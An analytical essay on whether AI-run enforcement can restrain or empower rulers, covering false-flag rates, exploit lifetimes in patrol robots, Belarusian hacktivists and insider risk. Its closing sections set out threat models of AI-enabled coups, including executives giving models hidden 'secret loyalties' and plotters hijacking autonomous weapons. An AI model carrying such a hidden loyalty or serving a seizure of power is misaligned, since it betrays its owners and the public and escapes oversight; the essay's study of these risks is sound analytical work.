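Even a single system with no unusual bias will wrongly flag many people if it searches a large population for something rare. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the example of a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. If it is right about 99% of both groups, it will probably catch all ten or miss one. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a real threat.

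The ruler can raise the threshold to reduce false flags, but the system will then miss more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Suppose the system gives everyone a risk score, innocent people's scores follow a bell curve, and the scores of real threats follow an identical curve centred four standard deviations higher. A threshold that flags 1% of innocent people catches about 95% of the threats. One that flags 0.1% of innocent people, or 1,000 in the example, catches 82%. One that flags only ten innocent people misses about 60% of the threats.

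Anastasopoulos and Lian give three reasons why better AI will not solve the problem:

- Dissidents are rare, so even a very accurate system flags more innocent people than real threats.
- People change their behaviour to avoid detection, so a model trained on last year's behaviour becomes less reliable.
- Local officials hide or invent incidents to please their superiors, and companies overstate how well their products work, so the ruler receives distorted data.

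The claim about rarity is too strong. If a better system moved the two curves six standard deviations apart, a threshold with only ten false flags would catch about 96% of the threats. A trade-off would remain, but it would matter little to the ruler. A shortage of evidence probably prevents such accuracy. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves say that AI is good at finding a known suspect and much worse at predicting who will become one. Someone who has not yet decided to join a protest may leave no evidence for even an excellent model to find.

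People can adapt by using coded language, leaving their phones at home and chatting privately, as Anastasopoulos and Lian mention, or by wearing masks and makeup that confuse cameras. But a movement that stays off public platforms will find it harder to recruit. More capable AI could also shorten the time a regime needs to retrain its models. The regime would still make errors, but its opponents would not necessarily gain from them.

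The argument about distorted data is the most persuasive, because a better model cannot recover an incident that nobody recorded. An automated force could weaken this argument, since robots and cameras can send data straight to the capital. But the ruler would then depend on the people who run the central system, and they also have reasons to make it look successful.

The dilemma restrains a ruler only if false flags cause the ruler problems. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that false flags anger the public and create a backlog of alerts for analysts to check. If each check takes half an hour, 10,000 flags need 5,000 hours of work, which 125 officers could finish in a 40-hour week. A state could manage that if it scanned once a year. If the scan produced 10,000 new flags every day, 625 officers would have to check them full time. A ruler with an automated force could skip the checks and send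 machines to detain everyone flagged.

Public anger may not restrain a determined regime either. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, Iran's street cameras did not make women obey the dress code or prevent mass protests in January 2026. The regime survived through extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000. A government willing to use such violence would hardly be deterred by anger over 10,000 wrongful detentions. The dilemma is therefore better evidence that automated enforcement would hurt innocent people than that a ruler would refrain from using it.

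### China's health codes

During the covid pandemic, China's health codes gave each person a green, yellow or red status on their phone. The colour could determine whether someone could travel, enter public places or leave home. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the system put some people in quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. According to one Chinese article they cite, errors in phone positioning were to blame.

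In Henan province in 2022, bank customers who could not withdraw their savings planned to travel and protest. Local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them. The software did not malfunction, and the officials did not need to persuade railway guards that the savers were a threat. A guard who might have refused to turn people away for wanting their money back would see the same red code as for an infected traveller. Shared data can therefore remove a human check even when people do the enforcing.

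Anastasopoulos and Lian call sudden swings between strict and loose control "threshold whiplash", and regard the end of China's covid restrictions as an example. Protests spread to several cities in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced its largest relaxation since the pandemic began. This suggests that anger at rigid rules can force a government to change them. How much the health codes contributed is less clear, because people were protesting against lockdowns in general and the economy was under strain. The authorities later detained or pressured some of the protesters.

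### The Minab school strike

Old data may have contributed to a much deadlier error in 2026. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

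Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, so the cause remains in dispute. If an old record was to blame, more accurate weapons would not have helped, because they would still have hit the recorded location.

### What human discretion corrects and what it adds

People catch some errors that software repeats. Toups and colleagues easily labelled faces that all three commercial systems had misread. Before Robodebt, human investigators did more to examine mismatches between tax and welfare records, and an investigator could have asked whether someone had worked for only part of the year. But a person can correct a mistake only with enough information and the authority to act on it, and the guard looking at a red code in Henan had neither.

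People also make errors of their own, and these can be widely shared. Hedden and Raghavan cite research in which hiring managers overrated attractive candidates and underrated those with foreign accents. When Toups and colleagues compared skin specialists with AI models on medical images, the specialists were more likely than the models to all be right or all be wrong about the same case. But the models agreed with one another more often on darker skin, both when they were right and when they were wrong, while the specialists did not show that difference.

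Prejudice varies widely between organisations. In a large American experiment, Kline and colleagues sent employers job applications under names that suggested different races. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a callback by 2.1 percentage points on average, but about a fifth of the firms accounted for nearly half of the racial bias. An applicant could therefore escape much of it by applying elsewhere. Similarly, a resident stopped by a prejudiced officer may meet a fairer one the next day, but if every robot used the same prejudiced rule, the resident would face it anywhere in the country.

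But a single rule is easier to correct. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm instead of many. An investigator could test the rule on thousands of invented cases, and a single update could change every robot's behaviour, while retraining 10,000 prejudiced officers would take years. However, the investigator would need access to the software and a government willing to make the change. In Henan, the officials who could change the codes were reportedly misusing them.

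## How long an exploitable flaw stays usable

A flaw in an automated force restrains a ruler only if someone has a working exploit when it is needed. A 2017 study found that secret exploits lasted nearly seven years on average, long enough for opponents to find one and save it for an emergency. AI has since made flaws much quicker to find. Faster discovery probably shortens the life of an exploit where owners repair their software quickly, but it leaves attackers more known flaws to use where repairs are slow.

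### From a flaw to a stopped force

For opponents to stop a force of patrol robots, six things have to go right:

1. The robots' software contains a flaw that someone could exploit. This is close to certain in any large program.
2. The opponents find the flaw or buy the knowledge of it.
3. They turn it into a working exploit. Many flaws only make a program misbehave in ways that nobody can control.
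4. They get the exploit to the robots, perhaps by radio, through an update server or on a memory card.
5. The flaw stays open until the day they need it.
6. The exploit works on enough robots. In the middle of a staged rollout, for example, half the force may already run a version without the flaw.

If each step has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds 26% of the time. Making any one step certain raises this only to 33%.

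Opponents also get little practice. Testing the exploit on a robot in service could leave records that reveal the flaw, so opponents would need a stolen robot, whose software might be out of date. After the first real use, once the operators see what happened, the exploit will work only until they repair the flaw.

### How long secret exploits used to last

The best-known data on the fifth step come from Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study published by RAND, an American research organisation. It covers 207 exploits for zero-days, which are flaws the defender does not know about. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and came from a private research group whose work the study treated as a stand-in for that of a national intelligence agency. Most targeted ordinary products, including Windows and Linux.

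The exploits took a median of only 22 days to build and then lasted an average of 6.9 years before the flaw became public. About a quarter of the flaws became public within a year and a half, while another quarter were still secret after nine and a half years. Ablon found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would last, perhaps because the sample was small. Opponents with a single exploit would therefore have trouble knowing how long they could wait to use it.

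Some flaws could not be clearly classed as alive or dead. A software maker may rewrite part of a program for another reason and unknowingly remove a flaw. Opponents of a ruler might then discover on the day of a protest that their exploit no longer works.

### A simple survival model

Suppose a working exploit is equally likely to fail on any day, however old it is, and lasts L years on average. The probability that it still works after t years is

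exp(−t/L)

With L = 6.9, the model gives 80% of flaws still usable after 1.51 years and 25% after 9.53 years. The shares in Ablon's data were 75% and 25%, so the model fits well but slightly underestimates early failures. The table shows the results for shorter lifetimes.

| Mean lifetime | Still works after one month | After six months | After two years | At least one of ten works after two years |
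|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 99% | 93% | 75% | almost 100% |
| 2 years | 96% | 78% | 37% | 99% |
| 6 months | 85% | 37% | 2% | 17% |

An exploit with a mean lifetime of six months is useful to people who plan to act next month, but almost useless as a reserve against a coup that may come in two years. For a 90% chance that at least one exploit survives two years, the coup's opponents would need to save about 125.

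The last column also assumes that the ten exploits fail independently. If one thorough review of the robots' code would expose all ten, having ten is no better than having one, and the 17% falls to 2%.

Opponents would do better to keep replacing their exploits. If they build f new ones a year and each lasts L years on average, they will typically have fL working at any time. If the exploits arrive and fail independently, the chance of having at least one on a given day is 1 − exp(−fL). For a 90% chance, fL must be about 2.3, which takes one new exploit every three years if L is 6.9 years, but between four and five a year if L is six months.

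AI could change both f and L. If it let opponents build exploits ten times as fast but made each one last a tenth as long, fL would stay the same. But a group that stopped looking would soon have no usable exploits, so shorter lifetimes favour permanent organisations over a few people who once found a flaw.

### The dispute over rediscovery

An exploit's lifetime depends heavily on rediscovery, which happens when someone else independently finds the same flaw. In Ablon's data, about 5.7% of the secret flaws became public this way in a typical year, and 0.87% in a typical 90 days. The yearly figure looks low beside the average lifetime of 6.9 years, because a steady loss of 5.7% a year would give an average of about 17 years. The figure is a median, so a few years with many discoveries hardly affect it, which may help explain the gap.

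In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris argued that rediscovery is more common than earlier studies had suggested. They examined more than 2,600 flaws in two web browsers, the Android phone system and a widely used encryption library, and found that 12.7% had been reported by at least two independent parties. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. An earlier version of the paper had higher figures for the browsers, partly because it counted automatically generated reports as separate discoveries.

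The two studies measured different things, so both may be right. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had reported to the software's makers. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure, probably because several people had searched the same code at about the same time. RAND studied flaws that a skilled group had kept secret. Such a group can combine minor flaws that others would ignore, as Herr and colleagues point out, so its exploits may be harder to rediscover.

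The dispute matters less here than it did to the American government, which had to decide which flaws to report and which to keep for spying. If we treat all these rates as yearly, although the higher ones are not, an exploit would more likely than not survive a two-year wait at any of them. The probability is 89% at RAND's rate, 76% at the overall rate of Herr and colleagues, and 61% at the Android rate, which is the highest.

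Discoveries come in clusters, which is a bigger problem for the simple model. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years before two teams found it within days of each other. If a new AI model lets thousands of people search old code at once, they may find many such flaws in the same month, and ten exploits that had looked independent could fail together.

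RAND's figure also misses secret rediscoveries. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the study measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy mainly worry about rivals who find a flaw and don't disclose it. A ruler's opponents could still use the exploit after a secret rediscovery. But for civilians, secret rediscovery is more dangerous than public rediscovery, because a foreign state could have a way into the same robots and the owner would have no reason to close it.

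### Lifetimes differ between products

In a later RAND study for the US Marine Corps, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues found much shorter lifetimes. They used public records of 233 flaws, most of which attackers had exploited, and measured the time from the last major update before each flaw was discovered to the release of a fix. The median was 82 days for desktop operating systems, 91 for phones, 167 for industrial control systems and 1,169 for home network equipment such as routers.

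Those medians are probably too short for secret exploits in general. The records include only flaws that someone found and repaired, so they omit those that remain secret. The date of the last major update is also only a guess at when the flaw first appeared, and the categories for industrial systems and home equipment contained just eight flaws each. An exploit against a modern, well-maintained product may last well over 82 days but well under 6.9 years.

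Phone makers released minor updates every 20 days on average, compared with every 178 days for makers of industrial control systems. A patrol robot's update schedule could resemble either, depending on how its owner maintains it.

Tierney and colleagues also estimated the cost of keeping at least five cyber weapons working at all times. Most scenarios cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years, because the programme had to keep replacing tools that stopped working. The most pessimistic scenario cost about $625 million. Opponents who need only one working exploit for one kind of robot could spend far less, but they would also have to replace it whenever it stopped working.

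### AI speeds up discovery

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and assessed finding flaws and building exploits separately, which are the second and third steps of the chain. At building exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage at finding flaws was less clear.

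Twenty-one notable organisations recorded about 3.6 times as many serious flaws in May 2026 as their 2025 average. But Epoch AI points out that Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model, so some of the increase may reflect more searching rather than better searching. Either way, an exploit's holder can use it for less time if somebody else finds the flaw.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The benchmark gives the model a description of each flaw, so it tests an easier task than finding an unknown one.

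The public totals have grown too. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws for 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

If that stable share applies to both years, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from about 670 to 1,400. Google's researchers, who count much more strictly, also found an increase, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig 2026, *Google*). The low share is weak evidence about robots. Attackers ignore most flaws because they have easier ways to steal money, whereas a ruler's opponents might work for months on the one flaw that stops the force.

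### Repairs decide who benefits

AI greatly benefits owners who can find and repair flaws quickly. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many repairs as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Any of these repairs may remove a flaw that someone else was saving to exploit later.

A single search might not remove every exploit. Suppose it finds 85% of the flaws in a robot's software, each flaw is equally likely to be missed, and opponents have ten exploits. There would be an 80% chance that at least one exploit survives. The true figure is probably lower, because opponents using similar AI would have found the same easy flaws as the owner.

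Repairs can fall behind in open-source software, which anyone may read and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November, but the company's public ledger marked only 217 as fixed.

This comparison makes the backlog look worse than it is. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 repaired flaws out of the 5,087 it had reported to the software's maintainers, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are only the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, and that neither figure includes repairs that companies such as Microsoft make privately to their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

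Even by Anthropic's figures, maintainers had received reports of about 4,450 flaws that had no fix. Not all of them are dangerous, or even real. The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports and judged that 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones. But a list of several thousand unrepaired flaws would be valuable to anyone who stole it, and many robots probably contain some of the same open-source code.

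The ledger does not settle the dispute over rediscovery. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats more than 1,600 entries marked as duplicates as a sign that other people found the unrepaired flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings, so the number does not measure how often outsiders find the same flaw.

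AI can also repair flaws, but its results have been less impressive than at finding them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to repair six serious flaws under various conditions. The models seldom closed every route to the flaw without also changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, but a hasty repair that changes how an armed robot behaves could be worse than the flaw.

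AI can also make robots that haven't installed a repair easier to attack. Greig reports that Google's researchers see attackers getting better at using AI to study repairs and exploit the flaws those repairs fix. Suppose AI cuts the average time to find a flaw from 6.9 years to one month. If the owner updates every robot within a week, an exploit lasts about five weeks. If robots wait an average of six months for their updates, it lasts about seven months, and for most of that time anyone who obtains the repair can work out how to attack the remaining robots.

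An exploit would therefore stay usable for less time in both cases. But when the owner is slow, many more people can build one. This makes it more likely that somebody can stop the force on a given day, and also that somebody can take command of it.

A competent regime would probably have an advantage over its opponents. It has its robots' original code, while its opponents may have only a captured machine, and it can order its engineers to install fixes. It may also have better AI. A regime that buys robots abroad, lacks engineers or fears its own programmers would lose much of this advantage.

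### Isolation and verified software

Owners can also block the fourth step by keeping exploits from reaching the robots. The most direct way is to put the robots' computers on a separate network with no internet connection. Ablon recommends this physical isolation and adds that defenders must also watch devices and removable media, since a technician's memory stick can carry an exploit onto the isolated network. Patrol robots are harder to isolate than office computers because they must receive orders by radio, and their cameras and microphones take in whatever people nearby show or say to them.

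Software signing closes another route by stopping outsiders from installing their own software. The maker attaches a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and each robot rejects any update without a valid one. Someone who steals the key can still install software, and if the whole force accepts one key, the thief can send an update to every robot. The maker's own software can also contain flaws despite its valid signature, and an attacker may be able to exploit such a flaw in a running program without installing anything.

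A stronger measure is to prove mathematically that parts of the software meet their specification. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers proved that the code meets its specification and that, when configured correctly, it keeps programs separate from one another. If an attacker takes over the program that runs a robot's camera, the kernel should prevent that program from interfering with the one that controls the robot's weapon.

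DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this idea on an uncrewed Boeing helicopter. Its professional hackers began with control of the part of the computer that handled the camera, but they could not get from there to the flight controls. This is good evidence that verified separation can contain a break-in, though it came from one team attacking one aircraft. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as expected. It would not help if the program in charge of the weapon itself had a flaw, or if someone with a valid password sent a false order.

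Each of these protections makes repairs slower. Someone has to carry updates to a separate network, often by hand, and the holders of the signing key must approve them. Engineers who change a verified component must redo part of the proof, which takes specialists whom few governments employ in large numbers. An old flaw may therefore go unrepaired for years in an isolated system.

Suppose opponents have a 50% chance of getting an exploit to a force with a fast, connected network, where exploits last six months on average. They have a 5% chance against an isolated force, where exploits last 6.9 years. If they act after one month, they succeed about 42% of the time against the connected force and 5% against the isolated one. If they must wait two years, their chances are about 1% and 4%. Isolation gives much better protection against an attack after one month, but in this example it helps opponents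 who wait two years.

The same delay affects civilians. Isolation makes it harder for a foreign state to take command of the robots remotely, which is a large benefit. But if a software error causes the robots to detain the wrong people, isolation will also delay the correction.

### Weaknesses in trained models

The evidence so far concerns flaws in code that people can locate and change. If a robot crashes when it receives a badly formed message, an engineer can add a check to the code that reads messages, and the same fix will work on every robot running that program. Weaknesses in a trained model are usually harder to remove, because no single learned number contains the mistake.

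To fix the robots that mistake a folded red umbrella for a rifle, their makers would have to collect many pictures of umbrellas, train the model further, and then test it on everything else it is supposed to recognise, since the new training could make it miss real rifles. This might take weeks even if everyone already knew about the problem. Adding a hand-written rule that makes the robots ignore anything red and folded would be faster, but someone could then hide a rifle by wrapping it in red cloth.

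Retraining a model on the same data may leave the weakness in place. Opponents could then keep using a trick through several updates, each of which would have fixed an ordinary software flaw. But a trick can also stop working by accident when a new model processes its inputs differently, much as an exploit can fail when a programmer rewrites old code.

Isolation and verified software give little protection against weaknesses in a robot's vision. To exploit one, a person needs only to stand in front of the camera with the right object, so the fourth step of the chain takes almost no effort. A verified kernel would deliver the picture to the model unaltered, and the model would still classify the object as a rifle. But such a trick usually affects only the robots whose cameras capture it.

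## Who could exploit a flaw: dissidents, insiders, foreign states and coup plotters

Dissidents, engineers who maintain the machines, foreign intelligence services and officials planning a coup could all exploit the same flaw in an automated force. Dissidents are probably the worst equipped, because most of the others have better access or more money. Dissident hackers have stolen police secrets from authoritarian governments and disrupted public services, but there is no well-documented case of them stopping an armed unit.

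The table shows the usual position of each group. One person can belong to several, since an engineer may also be a dissident and a coup plotter may work for a foreign state.

| Group | Skill and money | Access | Secrecy | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissidents | A few skilled volunteers who depend on donations | From outside, sometimes with help from officials | Hard to keep, because police try to infiltrate them | Exposing abuses or stopping the force |
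| Insiders | Detailed knowledge of one system and little need for money | Passwords, code or signing keys they already hold | Easy until someone checks the records | Anything from conscience to a bribe |
| Foreign states | Large permanent teams | Years of patient intrusion, or pressure on a supplier | Usually good | Spying, war or influence over the ruler |
| Coup plotters | Possibly the state's own hackers and best AI | Official authority over part of the force | Hard to keep from the rest of the government | Taking command |

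### Police archives in Belarus

The Belarusian Cyber Partisans provide the best evidence of what dissident hackers can do. The group formed in 2020, after President Alexander Lukashenko claimed victory in a rigged election and police crushed the protests that followed. Charter 97, a Belarusian news site, reported that the group had about 15 self-taught members in 2021. A member interviewed in 2022 by Gallagher, in *Hacktivists wage cyberwar on Putin's supply lines*, said it had about 60, only about ten of whom took part in the hacking.

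In 2021 the group copied 5.3 million recordings of tapped phone calls from the Interior Ministry, according to Schrijver and Ducheine, who analysed its operations for a Dutch military journal. In one call that the hackers released, a colonel tells a subordinate to arrest and beat peaceful protesters, most of them women. CEPA, an American research institute, reports that the hackers also took ten years of emergency calls, which included the personal details of informers, and the traffic police database, which identified special vehicles used by the police and secret services. DW's *Belarus hackers vow to overthrow regime* describes a ministry database called Street Riots that listed almost 39,000 people, mostly for taking part in protests.

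The hackers said that disaffected members of the security forces helped them, Charter 97 reports. Former officers in ByPol, an exile organisation, then analysed and authenticated the files. One of them, Aliaksandr Azarau, was a lieutenant colonel who left after he heard commanders order attacks on peaceful protesters. Gallagher describes how ByPol used 10 million stolen passport and licence photographs to build its own facial recognition system, which it runs on videos of officers beating protesters and on pictures of suspected spies.

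Much of the stolen material appears to be genuine. In The Record's *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war*, the group's spokeswoman, Yuliana Shemetovets, says that investigative journalists at Bellingcat and Belsat verified what they received. The head of the Belarusian KGB also admitted on state television that hackers had attacked personal data, though he blamed foreign intelligence services.

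Opponents of an automated force would have fewer helpers like Azarau, who changed sides because of an order given to people and brought two decades of police experience with him.

### The railway attacks

In January 2022, as Russian troops arrived in Belarus before the invasion of Ukraine, the Cyber Partisans encrypted computers belonging to the state railway. The group offered to unlock the computers if the government released 50 political prisoners and the Russian troops left. Schrijver and Ducheine report that the hackers found the network easy to enter because the equipment was old and employees used pirated software. An internal document that the hackers published contained a request to replace workstations that still ran Windows XP, an operating system from 2001.

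The railway confirmed that online ticket sales had stopped for what it called "technical reasons". SentinelOne, an American security company, could not confirm the encryption but thought the hackers' screenshots showed privileged access to the network. In March the railway was still opening 50 extra ticket offices while it restored its systems.

According to SecurityWeek's *Belarus Hacktivists Target Railway in Anti-Russia Effort*, Shemetovets said the group had also entered the signalling and control system in December but left it alone for safety reasons. Nobody outside the group has confirmed this. If true, it was the closest the group had come to controlling heavy machinery, though getting into a control system is easier than operating it safely.

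The group announced a further attack days after the invasion began, this time to slow Russian troops on their way to Ukraine. A former railway worker reported that train systems in Minsk and Orsha were "paralyzed", but Bloomberg could not verify the hackers' claims (Fortune, 2022). Emily Ferris of RUSI, a British defence institute, was sure that the loss of automated signalling had slowed the Russians, since trains had to move slowly and fewer could use the line at once. She could not tell how much of the chaos came from sabotage and how much from poor Russian planning. Other Belarusians physically damaged signalling equipment during the same weeks, according to Belarus Digest.

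The government met neither demand. Schrijver and Ducheine judge that the January attack had only a marginal military effect, although about 6,000 news articles mentioned the group at the time. Lukashenko stayed in power and, according to The Economist's *Meet the hackers* (2023), used the militant opposition to justify even fiercer repression. Shemetovets told The Record that the group has limited ability to bring about a revolution, partly because Russia might send troops to save the regime.

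Since then the Cyber Partisans have become more capable. In July 2025 they and a pro-Ukrainian group, Silent Crow, claimed an attack that made the Russian airline Aeroflot cancel more than 100 flights. In November 2026 the two groups said they had wiped servers at Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency, after six months inside its network. Rosstat confirmed an attack but denied losing protected data (Antoniuk 2026, *Russia's statistics agency confirms cyberattack claimed by Belarusian and Ukrainian hackers*). The Cyber Partisans also say they have access to hundreds of systems in Russia and Belarus, a claim Antoniuk could not verify (2026, *Belarusian hacktivists admit to 2023 breach of Russian state healthcare network*).

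### Why a leak is easier than a shutdown

In August 2021 a group of hackers in Iran calling itself Edalat-e Ali, or Justice of Ali, had a similar success against Tehran's Evin prison, releasing security footage of guards beating inmates. The hackers had also taken over computers in the control room, according to The Record's *Hacktivists leak videos of abuse in Iran Evin prison*. Zero Day's *Hackers Leak Surveillance Camera Videos Purportedly Taken From Inside Iran's Evin Prison* describes a guard watching as the monitors cut out one after another.

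Iranian authorities first claimed that Israel had hired actors to make the videos, then admitted that the videos were real, according to DW's *Videos confirm systemic abuse in Iran's jails*. DW's *Iran* (2021) reports that the head of the prison system apologised for "unacceptable behavior". This was a rare concession, but because the guards still had the keys, losing the monitors freed nobody.

These attacks leaked data or disrupted services, neither of which amounts to stopping an armed force. To leak data, attackers have to read a database only once, at any time, and even a small part of it can be damaging. Publishing 5% of the tapped calls would still have shamed the Belarusian police. To disrupt a service, attackers have to control important computers long enough to lock or erase them, and the owner can eventually restore them from backups. To stop an automated force, opponents have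 to reach machines that move around, get past whatever protects their software and affect most of them during the hours that matter, since stopping 5% of 10,000 patrol robots would leave 9,500 on the streets.

Timing is also harder. The Cyber Partisans spent months inside Rosstat and chose when to strike, but they would have to respond to a massacre or a stolen election when it happened. They try to solve this by keeping access to many systems in reserve. Shemetovets told The Record that they could lose some of that access by taking a single week off. A stock of exploits similarly shrinks when nobody replaces the ones that stop working.

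Some robots are much easier to attack than a ministry. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several robots from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, including its Go2 robot dog, which Nottinghamshire Police in England had begun to test. IEEE Spectrum's *Security Flaw Turns Unitree Robots Into Botnets* (2025) explains that someone within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot. Because the affected models all accepted the same built-in key, a captured robot could take over others nearby without further human help.

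This is a clear example of a common-mode weakness in real robots, and attackers could use it either to disable the robots or to take control of them. Unitree said soon afterwards that it had fixed most of the problems. The robots were unarmed commercial products, and a government would probably protect armed ones better. But police forces often buy commercial equipment, and a robot working in a crowd is within Bluetooth range of many people.

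### Fewer people, each with more power

When a ruler replaces police officers with machines, fewer people can refuse an order, but each of them can do much more. A force of 10,000 officers can still clear a square if 100 of them refuse, but one engineer out of 100 may be able to disable an entire robot force by sending it a faulty update.

Engineers who write or approve the robots' updates could add a hidden instruction. A vendor's maintenance staff might have access to every robot the company has sold, perhaps in several countries. An operator who supervises 200 machines from a control room could send all of them to the wrong place. Unlike a soldier who lowers a rifle, any of these people could pretend the result was an accident.

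Whether insiders' access helps dissidents depends on who the insiders are. An engineer who objects to a massacre could stop it, which would restore some of the check that soldiers used to provide. The same access would let an engineer sell control of the force to a foreign government or take part in a coup. The ruler will try to hire loyal people, and vetting 100 engineers is far easier than vetting 10,000 officers.

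A common safeguard is to require two people to approve every update. Suppose 20 people can approve one, and each has a 2% chance of deciding to abuse this power in a given year. If one approval is enough, the chance that at least one person is willing to abuse it that year is about 33%. If two are required, the chance that at least two people are willing is about 6%, and they would still have to find each other. The rule makes treason and theft harder, but it also makes it harder for an engineer to act on conscience.

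Hackers outside the country can affect insiders even when they fail to recruit any. Shemetovets told The Record that an attack on a state agency can set off a purge, as the regime looks for whoever helped. The purge makes the government less stable, but it may also remove officials who would have helped the hackers later. The hackers are wary of infiltrators too. KGB agents have posed as computer experts to join the Cyber Partisans, so the group takes up to six months to check a new member.

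Forethought considers insiders the most serious threat at the companies that develop the AI, especially senior executives. An executive could give a model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person while appearing to serve its owner. If armies later used that model to run or design their robots, the executive could command the robots without hacking into any system. Ordinary security rules often exempt the most senior people, so Forethought wants rules that also apply to them.

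### What foreign services want

Foreign intelligence services have the money and patience that dissidents lack. A member of the Cyber Partisans told Gallagher that, with a government agency's budget, the group would have attacked every day and quickly brought down Lukashenko. But a government that pays for such hacking also decides how to use it.

Iranian authorities are believed to use Tehran's traffic cameras to identify and pursue protesters. The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* cites a Financial Times report that Israel had gained access to the camera network years earlier. Israel used the cameras to follow the bodyguards of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who was killed in an air strike on 28 February 2026. The Jewish Chronicle, citing the same report, adds that Israel interfered with parts of several nearby phone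 towers so that the bodyguards' phones seemed busy and nobody could warn them.

That comes closer than any of the other cases to disabling an armed unit, since it briefly cut off a protection team when it was needed. It also shows how a spy's interests can conflict with a protester's, because protesters would have wanted the cameras disabled, while Israel needed them working to track people. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* reports that security researchers consider similar cameras around the world easy to exploit, so other governments may be making the same choice.

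With an automated force, a foreign state would have still more options. It could keep its access secret until a war, threaten the ruler with it, or give control of the force to a general it prefers. It might even warn a friendly ruler about a flaw that dissidents had found. It might also want to free the population, but it would weigh that aim against these other options.

Dissidents and foreign states can cooperate when their aims overlap. The Cyber Partisans said in 2021 that they were not working with any foreign government but were open to it, and by 2024 they were giving data from hacked Russian companies to Ukrainian intelligence. Such cooperation makes it easier for the regime to call its opponents foreign agents. Outsiders also cannot easily tell activist hackers from state hackers. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher whom Gallagher cites, warned that governments sometimes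 pose as activist hackers, though he thought the Cyber Partisans looked like a real grassroots group.

### Forethought's route from hacking to a coup

Coup plotters have the strongest reason to want seizure instead of disablement, since they need a force of their own. Forethought's 2025 report sets out how they might get one:

1. Armies deploy fully autonomous weapons widely, because they fear falling behind their rivals.
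2. One AI project has much better models for military research than the others, so its AI designs most of these weapons. Working in a hurry, it reuses the same techniques and software, and most of the weapons end up with the same vulnerabilities.
3. A small group has exclusive access to AI that is far better at hacking than anyone else's. It finds these vulnerabilities first.
4. The group attacks many systems at once, disabling some and taking command of the rest.
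5. The part it commands is enough to seize power, because nothing is left to oppose it.

In the report's example, the coup plotter is a president. The government has centralised AI development, and only the president and a few senior officials can use the best hacking models. When the legislature resists, the president hacks the country's own military robots, uses some of them to impose martial law and dissolves the legislature, without having to persuade any general to take part.

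The last step relies on the history of coups. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power if the rest of the army didn't intervene. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, explains why in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), drawing on a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they try to join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers who prefer the old government may still obey the new one.

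This kind of bluff would fail on robots because their behavior would not depend on who seemed to be winning. But Davidson argues that a coup could succeed with 10% of AI systems secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Designing robots to stop when in doubt protects civilians from faulty machines, but it also gives a plotter the inaction that a coup needs.

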